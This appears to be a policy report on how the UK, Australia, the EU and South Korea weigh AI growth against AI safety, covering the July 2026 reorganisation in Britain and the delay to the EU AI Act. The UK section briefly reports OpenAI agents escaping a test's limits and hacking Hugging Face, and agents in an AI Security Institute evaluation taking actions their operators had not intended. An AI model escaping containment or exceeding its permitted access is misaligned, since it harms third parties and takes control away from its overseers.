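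Congress may now reconsider who has authority over export controls. Some lawmakers have suggested taking it away from Lutnick, who is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, according to *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026). The White House says that Trump has complete confidence in him. Moving the authority to Defense or State would end the dual mandate but might leave exporters waiting even longer, since neither department has a reason to speed up sales. A smaller change would fix the fault that Megaspeed exposed. If a majority of the interagency committee voted to list a company, the listing would take effect after a fixed number of days, whether or not Commerce had acted.

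## Does moving AI policy to the prime minister's office settle the conflict? The United Kingdom and Australia

In July 2026 Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that both promoted AI and tested its dangers. He moved AI strategy and the testing body, the AI Security Institute, to the offices at the centre of government that serve him. The White House, by contrast, had taken AI disputes away from the Commerce Department one at a time, usually after a public row. A prime minister can overrule any department, so the move should make disputes easier to end. But his offices are now responsible for both promoting AI and keeping it safe, and by December 2026 they had only begun to use his authority over departments.

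### One department for growth, online safety and testing

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023. He wanted Britain to be a "global science and technology superpower" by 2030, as Dunlop recalls in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank. The department took science from the business ministry and digital policy from the culture ministry, which made it responsible for the Online Safety Act of 2023, a law that obliges social media companies to protect their users. In November 2023, after a summit at Bletchley Park, the government set up the AI Safety Institute inside DSIT, the first such body in the world. After Labour came to power in 2024, it added the Government Digital Service and a team that builds AI tools for officials to the department,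 according to Penketh of BCS, the professional body for computing.

DSIT therefore had a dual mandate in practice. Its secretary of state courted AI investors and also employed the people who looked for faults in those investors' products. One minister could settle any clash quickly and in private, so outsiders could not see which goal had taken priority. From January 2025, the publicly visible decisions mostly favoured growth.

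That month the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and took up its 50 recommendations on computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. The plan supported the institute's work and also recommended that regulators report every year on how they had helped AI to grow.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to other programmes in his department. Critics who saw a retreat from safety were right on those two subjects. But Kyle also warned that future risks might come "from the models themselves", so loss of control stayed in the institute's remit. He gave the institute a new team to study criminal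 misuse with the Home Office. The narrower remit may have protected the institute, because few ministers want to be responsible for cutting work on national security.

### Growth duties and the missing AI bill

The government's general approach was to regulate AI at the point of use, so that the medicines regulator deals with a diagnostic tool and the financial regulator with a program that approves loans. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, restated this approach in a September 2025 parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

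Many of these regulators already have a small dual mandate. The Deregulation Act 2015 created a growth duty, in force since 2017, that requires them to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". In 2024 the government extended it to Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, and to the energy and water regulators. The duty is weak in law, since a regulator that has considered growth may still decide against it. In January 2026 the technology secretary increased the pressure by writing to 19 regulators. Narayan told Parliament in another answer headed *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) that they were to publish plans for "safe AI-powered innovation" by May and then report annually on how their approach had enabled innovation and growth. He mentioned no matching report on harms prevented. If the multitask model is right, officials who have to report only on growth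 will gradually spend more of their time on it.

Regulation at the point of use also leaves a gap, because a frontier model has thousands of uses and no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the promise in vaguer words. Ministers said the planned bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute independence from the department.

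Ministers delayed the bill in 2025, reportedly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government should require independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that for the "vast majority" of systems the rules should apply where people use them. The answer did not address the small minority of systems that the bill was meant to cover. DSIT closed without introducing the bill. Ministers had not decided what it should contain or announced that they had dropped it, so the conflict was postponed.

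### What moved in July 2026

At a House of Commons hearing in July, the committee's chair cited a Financial Times report that Burnham's advisers were concerned about the previous model of "unfettered tech boosterism" centred on the United States. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July, set out who would take over DSIT's work. The arrows below mean "answers to".

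| Responsibility | Before July 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DSIT → technology secretary → prime minister | AI Taskforce and Cabinet Office → prime minister |
| AI Security Institute | DSIT → technology secretary → prime minister | Cabinet Office, with the AI minister → prime minister |
| AI in the civil service | DSIT → technology secretary → prime minister | Cabinet Office → prime minister |
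| Government Digital Service | DSIT → technology secretary → prime minister | Culture department → culture secretary → prime minister |
| Online safety | DSIT → technology secretary → prime minister | Culture department → culture secretary → prime minister |
| Science and innovation | DSIT → technology secretary → prime minister | Business department → business secretary → prime minister |
| Security checks on foreign takeovers | Cabinet Office → prime minister | Business department → business secretary → prime minister |

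The business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), is clearly a promotion ministry. Taking the institute out of a department with a growth mission and giving BIST most of the support for new industries looks like the separation that the multitask model recommends. The last row of the table shows a change in the opposite direction. The Investment Security Unit examines foreign purchases of British companies, including AI companies, for threats to national security. Burnham moved it into the ministry that tries to attract foreign investment, which created a new dual mandate.

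The AI Taskforce complicates the separation further. It sits in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI. The fact sheet gives its purpose as driving the government's AI strategy and unlocking opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation", with no mention of safety. By October it was leading work on resilience to AI's risks as well as on seizing its potential, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). The Taskforce reports directly to Burnham. Its chair is Lord Vallance, who had resigned as science minister in July for personal reasons, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*.

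Narayan became Minister of State for AI, with posts in the Cabinet Office and BIST. He attends Cabinet and can argue his case there, but he ranks below the secretaries of state who run the big departments. His two posts make him responsible for both explaining the institute's warnings and helping the industry it warns about. This could make compromises quicker, but it also means that some disputes between growth and safety may still end inside one minister's office, as they did at DSIT.

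### The Institute for Government's objection

Dunlop calls the break-up a mistake. DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's own digital services. Two departments now support Narayan, but neither contains the Government Digital Service. That service moved to the culture department along with the team that builds AI tools for officials, although the Cabinet Office leads on getting officials to use AI. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and DSIT had only just recovered from being set up. Dunlop also doubts that being close to the prime minister brings results, because the Government Digital Service struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office. She argues that if Burnham thought DSIT was too weak, he could have given it more backing.

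In a statement to Parliament that Penketh quotes, the government argued that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy". Ministers therefore wanted to place DSIT's functions where they could do most for growth. Narayan presented his seat in Cabinet as a sign of Burnham's commitment to AI.

Both arguments are about growth and better public services, not about whether the people who test models should work for the people who attract investment. The reorganisation does better on that question than Dunlop allows, because the institute no longer belongs to a department whose success ministers measure mostly by investment. But her warning about unclear responsibilities also applies to safety, because a dispute can go unsettled for a long time when more than one body could be responsible for deciding it.

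### Letters in September

Parliament tested the new arrangement within weeks. In July several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised the case of Matt Clifford, who wrote the Action Plan. Clifford now chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it related to AI, and had taken a senior role at Anthropic.

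Two departments split the work of answering the letter. McDonald (2026), the science minister at BIST, replied on 18 September about ARIA and left the safety questions to Narayan. According to McDonald, officials had known about Clifford's plans since 31 July and had agreed in August that he could stay if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit Anthropic. Clifford announced the role on 2 September. Onwurah called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest, and on 6 September Clifford decided to resign as chair, writing that he did not want to distract from ARIA's work. BIST had judged the conflict manageable, but publicity changed the outcome, much as it did when the American government finally blacklisted Megaspeed. McDonald's account mentions no role for the centre of government in the decision.

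The other letter concerned regulation directly. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that oversees BIST, had written to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) confirmed a week later that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation, but had written an article for the Times instead. He told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". British ministers who want to change policy usually write to colleagues for their agreement. So in mid-September there was apparently no formal proposal from the AI minister for the Cabinet to accept or reject, and therefore nothing for a tie-breaker to settle.

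Ministers' public remarks that autumn were just as unsettled. Early in September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. At the Labour Party conference later that month, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the data centres to build it and because copyright law forbids the training. He saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports a lawyer's view that Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who copies protected work risks being sued by the copyright owners but probably commits no crime. A larger flaw in his argument is that people in Britain use models that American and Chinese companies train abroad,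 which a rule about training in Britain does not cover.

PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that on 1 October Narayan was looking for a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Eleven days later, in his Imperial College London speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He said that early factory laws had failed for lack of enforcement until the state appointed its first four factory inspectors in 1833, and concluded that institutions with expertise matter as much as laws. The comparison partly works against him, because the factory inspectors could enter a mill and penalise its owner, while the AI Security Institute cannot enter an AI company's premises or penalise the company.

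### The cyber bill

The centre made its most substantial decision on 19 October, a week after the speech, when the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill was already in the House of Lords and sets security duties for services such as hospitals, energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and consultation to follow.

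Smith (2026), in the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as much broader. If an energy company or data centre relies on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier to an essential service. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, order it to run its own tests and impose sanctions if it refused, wherever it was based. The power would presumably not cover a model that no essential service uses, however dangerous the model was.

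Smith objects that ministers added the clause at the last stage when they could make substantial changes, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. She also warns of economic harm, because Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer and companies may withhold the foreign models it depends on. She cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Losing access would harm security as well as growth, because British defenders use American models to find flaws in their software. The government's pilot programmes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments.

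The 7% fits her case poorly, though, because Britain had no law on frontier models. Other rules, or the companies' own priorities, must explain those delays. The EU has such a law, and its figure is four percentage points higher. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference, which is unlikely, a law of that kind would hold back about one release in 25.

The amendment is evidence that the centre can act. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering stronger rules, and the text was ready seven days later, whereas DSIT had spent two years on an AI bill without producing one. But the government decided only who would have the authority, and left what the rules would require to secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers make later. The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification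 rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the bill was still going through Parliament at the end of that month. It is too early to call the conflict resolved, because the hard argument about which tests a developer must pass and how long the tests may take will come when ministers draft the regulations, and BIST will then have a reason to object.

Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, did not think the amendment was enough. Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of statutory access to models, of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to halt a model's deployment. The committee oversees the promotion ministry, and it argues for stricter rules on economic grounds. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy and argues that this will not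 happen unless people trust the technology. On 30 November Burnham wrote about AI to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons committees. The *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) at least shows that the prime minister now answers to Parliament on AI personally.

### How an institute without powers gets its way

The AI Security Institute has never been a regulator. It has more than 100 technical staff and a much larger budget than its American counterpart, but it cannot make a company hand over a model, fine a company or stop a release. Its influence comes from its access to models, what it publishes and the advice it gives.

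Companies let the institute test their models before release because they get free expert criticism and can cite the results when customers or governments ask about safety. Companies fix or at least admit to weaknesses it finds, as the documents released with the latest American models show.

The institute also publishes its findings, which the American centre stopped doing in June 2026. Published findings are hard for a minister to ignore, and opponents can quote them if he does. In May the institute reported that the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) used that figure to explain why the government was spending £115 million on protection against AI-assisted biological threats and on responding to incidents caused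 by AI agents.

Advice to bodies that do have powers may matter most over time. The route is indirect:

1. The institute finds that AI agents can escape a certain kind of test environment.
2. It passes the evidence to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cybersecurity.
3. The centre writes a safeguard into its guidance or into the Cyber Assessment Framework, the standard that essential services use to check their security.
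4. A sector regulator holds a hospital or power company to that standard.

Narayan told Parliament in September that the government would consider changes of this kind and that the institute would supply evidence. The institute never gives orders, but its findings could still lead to a duty. The Home Office and the Ministry of Defence's laboratory receive similar advice on crime and weapons.

This influence ends when a company disagrees. Byrne's committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and the company assess a risk differently. On 12 October, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This was a request, since he had no power to make them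 comply.

The institute's access to unreleased models depends on the American government as well as on the companies. Narayan reported that ministers had worked with the laboratories and the American government for weeks "to retain access" to models before their release, including at a meeting hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. They succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by mid-October, but the weeks of lobbying suggest that its access is not secure. American export controls, which took two of Anthropic's models offline in the summer, could in principle shut out a British tester even if the company wanted to give it access.

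The institute can freely test models with openly released weights, but anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep using it whatever the tests find. In late September, Narayan himself said that testing was not enough and that countries had to strengthen their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

The institute also relies on its reputation, which it put at risk in 2026. During one of its evaluations, AI agents that had deliberately been given internet access took actions their operators had not intended. The institute stopped the work, investigated, published the results and has since tightened its controls. Publishing probably limited the damage, but a company that dislikes a finding can now point to the institute's own mistake. Keeping staff is another worry. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, appeared before Byrne's committee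 in October as co-founder of another organisation, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that calls for regulation put the institute on a "delicate path". The institute could lose the laboratories' goodwill if it had powers to compel and punish them, as could the American centre. Most of the laboratories are also foreign companies that a British court would struggle to reach. But if no part of government has such powers, a company can stop cooperating without penalty. Parliament could ease the problem by giving a minister or regulator the power to demand access and leaving the testing to the institute. The cyber bill amendment appears to do this, because the powers it creates belong to the government as a whole.

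### Australia's Office of AI

Australia is also moving AI policy towards its prime minister, but more loosely. Anthony Albanese is setting up an Office of AI within his department. Fraser, a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, writes that the office's role, resources and powers are unclear. It is also unclear what part the office will play in the "safety priorities" that several ministers jointly announced in 2026, which range from privacy law to AI at work.

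Fraser's criticism is based on what happened before the office existed. The government spent two and a half years consulting on mandatory guardrails, which would have given companies that supply or use high-risk AI basic duties of fairness, transparency and accountability. The consultation found that existing laws were inadequate. Ed Husic pushed for the proposal as industry minister, and it lost momentum after Tim Ayres replaced him in a May 2025 reshuffle. The government later abandoned it with almost no explanation and published a National AI Plan that focused on investment and relied on existing laws. The government also spent 15 months and A$200,000 assembling a body of expert advisers, then scrapped the body in February 2026.

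The dispute over the guardrails fails the test of a resolved conflict because, although the growth side won, no official or minister had to explain publicly why the consultation's findings no longer counted. An office beside the prime minister could have forced an explanation by making the departments argue their cases before someone who outranked them, but it could also have quietly dropped the proposal sooner. Which of the two happens depends on whether the office has a duty to hear the safety side and staff who can understand it.

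Britain has an advantage over Australia because it moved its AI testers to the centre of government along with its AI strategy. Australia's new AI Safety Institute belongs to the industry department, which promotes AI, so the Office of AI will have access to the prime minister but no testers of its own. The institute has A$29.9 million over four years for testing, advice and coordination across government, which Fraser considers far too little. Fraser wants it to have more money, more independence, stronger powers over AI companies and a clear relationship with the new office.

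## What happened when the European Union set competitiveness beside its AI Act?

The European Union (EU) faces the same conflict as Britain and Australia, but unlike them it has a binding general law on AI. Nobody in the EU has a prime minister's power to end an argument between departments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces part of the law through the same department that funds European AI, and the 27 member states have to enforce the rest. In July 2026, the EU postponed the law's rules for high-risk systems six days before they were due to start applying, partly to help its companies compete.

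### Duties by level of risk

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties according to how much harm a system could do. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, describes four levels. The top level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. The second covers high-risk systems, which carry most of the duties. For chatbots and image generators, the main duty is to make clear that people are dealing with AI or its output. Everything else, such as a spam filter, carries almost no duties.

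Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, including sorting job applications, scoring creditworthiness and marking exams. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, and AI inside a product they cover, such as a lift or a medical device, can be high-risk if people's safety depends on it. A company that sells a CV-sorting program must assess its risks, check the training data for bias, keep records, let a human overrule it and show that it is accurate and secure.

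The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, separately, because one model can have thousands of uses. Since August 2025 providers of new models have had to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of such models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

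The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order the provider to restrict or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company doesn't need permission to release a model in Europe, but the Commission's powers after release go well beyond those of the American testing centre or Britain's AI Security Institute.

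### From Draghi to the omnibus

In September 2024, less than six weeks after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He warned that Europe was falling behind in new technologies and counted the Act among the rules that burdened its young companies. In April 2025 the Commission followed with the AI Continent Action Plan, which concentrated on computing power, data and skills. The plan's main proposal on the Act was a help desk for companies that had to comply.

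In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause or grace period. But in September Draghi called for a halt to the high-risk stage, and on 18 November France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay. The next day the Commission proposed a longer delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws.

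The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the package, came into force on 27 July 2026. The table shows how the main dates moved.

| Duty | Original date | Commission's proposal | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission finds that standards are ready, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
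| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after that finding, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

The amendment also made some duties lighter. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough. "Small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small business but have fewer than 750 employees, get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. A component that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. By August 2027 the Commission must identify duties that it can limit because a product's own safety law protects people equally well. Member states got another year to open regulatory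 sandboxes.

On the safety side, the legislators added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by selling a system for making such material, or by selling one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the ban followed the scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. The ban protects real victims, but it is weak evidence of how the EU weighs growth against safety, because no industry ministry was defending these apps.

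### One office, two jobs

The AI Office belongs to the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, which also funds the industry. The department pays for AI Factories, where start-ups can use public supercomputers, and is planning larger "gigafactories". When the office started work in 2024, one of its five units handled regulation and another handled the safety of advanced models. The other three dealt with research, innovation and useful applications. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, therefore has to both promote and regulate European AI.

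The amendment expanded the AI Office's role in both supervising AI and promoting it. The office is now the only supervisor for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, and order a company to explain its system. A company that refuses to cooperate can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The office can also open an EU-wide sandbox for the same systems, and one purpose of a sandbox is "facilitating and accelerating access to the Union market". The office could therefore help a company bring a chatbot to market and later investigate the same chatbot.

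The multitask model predicts that such an office will favour the sandbox. Parliament and the governments added some protection. If a national authority suspects that a company under the AI Office's supervision has broken the law, the office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't. It must also publish its decisions on non-compliance, a duty the American testing centre does not have. Independent bodies must carry out any inspections the Act requires before a sale. The protection is weakest on funding. The amendment promises the office "adequate resources", but only within the ordinary budget procedure, so the people who set the budget can still underfund enforcement while funding the factories.

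### The bargaining

The Commission proposes EU laws, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must then agree on the text. There was little to negotiate on the delay itself because, according to Conventus Law, all three institutions had settled on the two dates before the decisive talks began. Parliament backed its opening position by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

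The main dispute was over how the AI Act applies to products whose safety laws are listed in Annex I. If a product's safety law is in Section A, the Act applies to the product directly, on top of that law. If it is in Section B, as the laws on cars and aircraft are, the EU must write AI requirements into that law instead. Parliament, with German support, wanted to move product laws from A to B, arguing that companies faced double regulation. The governments refused, and Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported on 23 April that they were deliberately heading for an open conflict. The talks broke down on this point around 2 a.m. on 29 April, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

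Ministers defended the stricter version, which is a little surprising because they have industries to look after. They may have feared inconsistent requirements, since every law that moves to Section B needs its own AI rules.

Negotiators met again and reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The deal moved only machinery to Section B. VDMA, the association of German machine builders, had demanded this change and said it would rather keep the original rules than accept a halfway solution. Makers of medical devices did not get the same change. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, told Bracy in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that this was a missed opportunity, because 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized and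 still face two sets of rules.

Two data protection bodies influenced the details. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to two of the Commission's proposals in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. One would have let companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias in their AI even when this was not strictly necessary. The other would have ended registration in a public database for systems that fall under Annex III but that companies exempt because they judge them harmless. Outsiders would then have been unable to see who had claimed an exemption.

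The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that the legislators restored both safeguards. The form is now shorter, and companies no longer have to summarise their reasons for the exemption on it, but they must still document those reasons and show them to an authority that asks.

| Party | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | A delay tied to the standards, lighter duties, more power for the AI Office | The delay with fixed dates, some lighter duties, the new powers |
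| Parliament | Fixed dates, the nudification ban, product laws moved to Section B | Fixed dates, the ban, only machinery moved |
| Council | The delay, with products kept under the Act | The delay, with all products except machinery kept |
| Data protection authorities | Strict limits on sensitive data, registration kept | Both, with a shorter registration form |
| Industry | A long pause, no double regulation | A pause of 12 to 16 months, relief for machine builders |
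| Consumer and civil rights groups | No weakening of the Act | The registration duty, an earlier date for marking AI content and the ban, but not the original high-risk dates |

The parties described the result differently. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, told Bracy that it created "dangerous loopholes", while a lobby group for large technology companies called the delay the "bare minimum". A coalition of privacy and civil rights groups saw the package as a rollback presented as simplification, according to The Next Web (2026). The two members of Parliament who steered the law through also disagreed about what they had done. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said they were "pressing the pause button" and cutting red tape, while Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, stressed that they had preserved the Act's architecture. Support had fallen by the final vote on 16 June, when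 423 members voted in favour, 57 voted against and 174 abstained, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Only 23 had abstained on the opening position.

### Late standards

The Commission's main argument for the delay was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but does not specify how to measure it. European standards bodies fill in such details, and a company that follows an officially published standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Many member states were also late to set up their authorities and approve the independent bodies that inspect certain products.

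The lack of standards was a problem for some companies. If no standard exists, the maker of a facial recognition system must have an approved body inspect the system before sale. If the member states have not approved any such body, the maker cannot legally sell the system, however safe it is.

But most Annex III systems are not in this position. Providers of software that sorts CVs or scores loan applicants check their own compliance, and they can do so without standards. This costs them more and leaves them less certain, which is hardest on small firms. The Commission could have proposed a delay only for biometric systems and products, and kept the date for hiring and credit software, where the harm falls on people who never chose the software.

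Critics can also argue that this gives companies that want more time a reason to work slowly on the standards, since companies supply many of the experts who write them. The Commission's first proposal would have strengthened that incentive by starting the countdown to the duties only when the Commission had declared the standards ready. Parliament and the Council removed that link, and the duties now begin on the fixed dates whether or not the standards are finished. CEN and CENELEC published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 14 months before the first of those dates, while the rest were still in development.

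The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay from the opposite side. Raposo believes that the Act regulates too much and sets overly demanding requirements for high-risk systems, and argues that Brussels has only postponed the problem, with changes "more cosmetic than real". If Raposo is right, late standards were only part of the problem, and companies will still find the duties too heavy when the standards arrive.

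### Germany

Germany played a large part in the delay. It made the November 2025 request with France, and in April 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised company leaders at the Hannover Messe, an industrial fair, to free industrial AI from a regulatory "straightjacket". Siemens, the engineering group, also called for an end to double regulation. Most other governments in the Council refused to weaken the rules for products, but Parliament was asking for much the same thing as Germany and won part of it. *AI Act Omnibus*, a statement by the BDI, the federation of German industry, lists the longer deadlines as concrete relief.

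Meanwhile, Germany was late in naming its enforcement authorities, which member states had to do by August 2025. The German law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year later and two days after the amendment that cited late national authorities as a reason for delay. A government that wants to postpone a European duty can therefore help its case by being slow, even unintentionally. An early election in February 2025 explains some of Germany's lateness.

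The law gave the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecommunications, post and railways. According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), it is now the market surveillance authority and the point of contact for other countries, and it receives complaints. The law's name includes both its goals, market surveillance and support for innovation. In a resolution passed with the law, the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, welcomed an "innovation-friendly" framework with little bureaucracy and called for effective surveillance.

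Another argument was about who would supervise AI inside products. In March 2026 the upper house, which represents the German states, asked for the Bundesnetzagentur to cover these products too, instead of the existing product inspectors, many of whom work for the states (Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*).

The Bundesnetzagentur therefore has a small dual mandate of its own, but it is better suited to enforcing the Act than an industry ministry would be. Its staff have spent decades imposing conditions on powerful companies, and it does not hand out subsidies to AI developers. How firmly it enforces the Act will depend partly on how much of its budget goes to inspectors rather than to advice for companies.

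### Settled or put off?

The main dispute was whether companies should have to meet the Act's high-risk duties as written. The EU changed the dates but left almost all of those duties unchanged, so by this report's test it postponed the conflict. South Korea made a similar choice with a grace period for its own AI law. If the standards are still unfinished in 2027, the governments, Parliament and the Commission can have the same argument again, knowing that the deadline has already moved once.

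The high-risk duties do not apply to a system first sold before the starting date unless its design later changes significantly. The delay therefore permanently exempts every system that reaches private customers in the extra months and is not significantly redesigned. For example, a company that launches a CV-sorting program in November 2027 can still sell the same program to private employers in 2035 without meeting the duties, whereas under the original date it would have had to comply from the first sale. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Companies that update their software often will benefit less from the delay.

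For machinery the EU decided more of the substance, but it left the hardest part to the Commission, which must add AI safety requirements to the machinery law in time for August 2028. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, by the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker. It argues that although manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, standards cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee. Its complaint about two years in limbo is partly unfair, since the duties for AI in lifts and toys also do not start before August 2028. But those duties will start automatically, while the machinery duties will start on time only if the Commission has written them.

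The disputes over the registration rule and the limits on sensitive data come closer to being resolved, because legislators chose between opposing positions. These decisions are only a few months old, though.

The EU's best example of a resolved conflict is its oldest, over general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted the makers of these models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, while Parliament wanted binding duties. The compromise that December, which has held since, put light duties on all such models and heavier ones on the most powerful. The companies that asked for a pause in July 2025 wanted it to cover these duties too, but the duties took effect on time a month later, and the omnibus did not change their dates. Companies have kept releasing most of their models in Europe, but the effect on safety can't be measured yet because the Commission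 could not fine a provider until August 2026.

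## Can one law serve both goals? South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan have each written AI promotion and AI safety into a single act, while the European Union regulates AI through one law and funds its AI industry through other programmes. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, supports AI companies and places duties on them, and one ministry administers both parts. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 places almost no duties on companies and puts the prime minister in charge of AI policy.

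### What the Korean act contains

South Korea's National Assembly spent more than four years on AI bills, merged 19 of them into one, and passed it in December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions. Under Article 1, the law is meant both to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). No article ranks one purpose above the other.

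The table follows the English text from KLRI (2026), a Korean institute that translates legislation.

| Articles | Subject | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | The president's AI strategy committee | Both |
| 12 | The AI Safety Institute | Safety |
| 13–26 | Research, training data, small firms, start-ups, exports, AI clusters, data centres | Promotion |
| 27–30 | Ethics principles, voluntary ethics committees, help with certification | Safety, mostly without duties on companies |
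| 31–36 | Transparency, safety, high-impact AI, representatives of foreign companies | Safety, with duties on companies |
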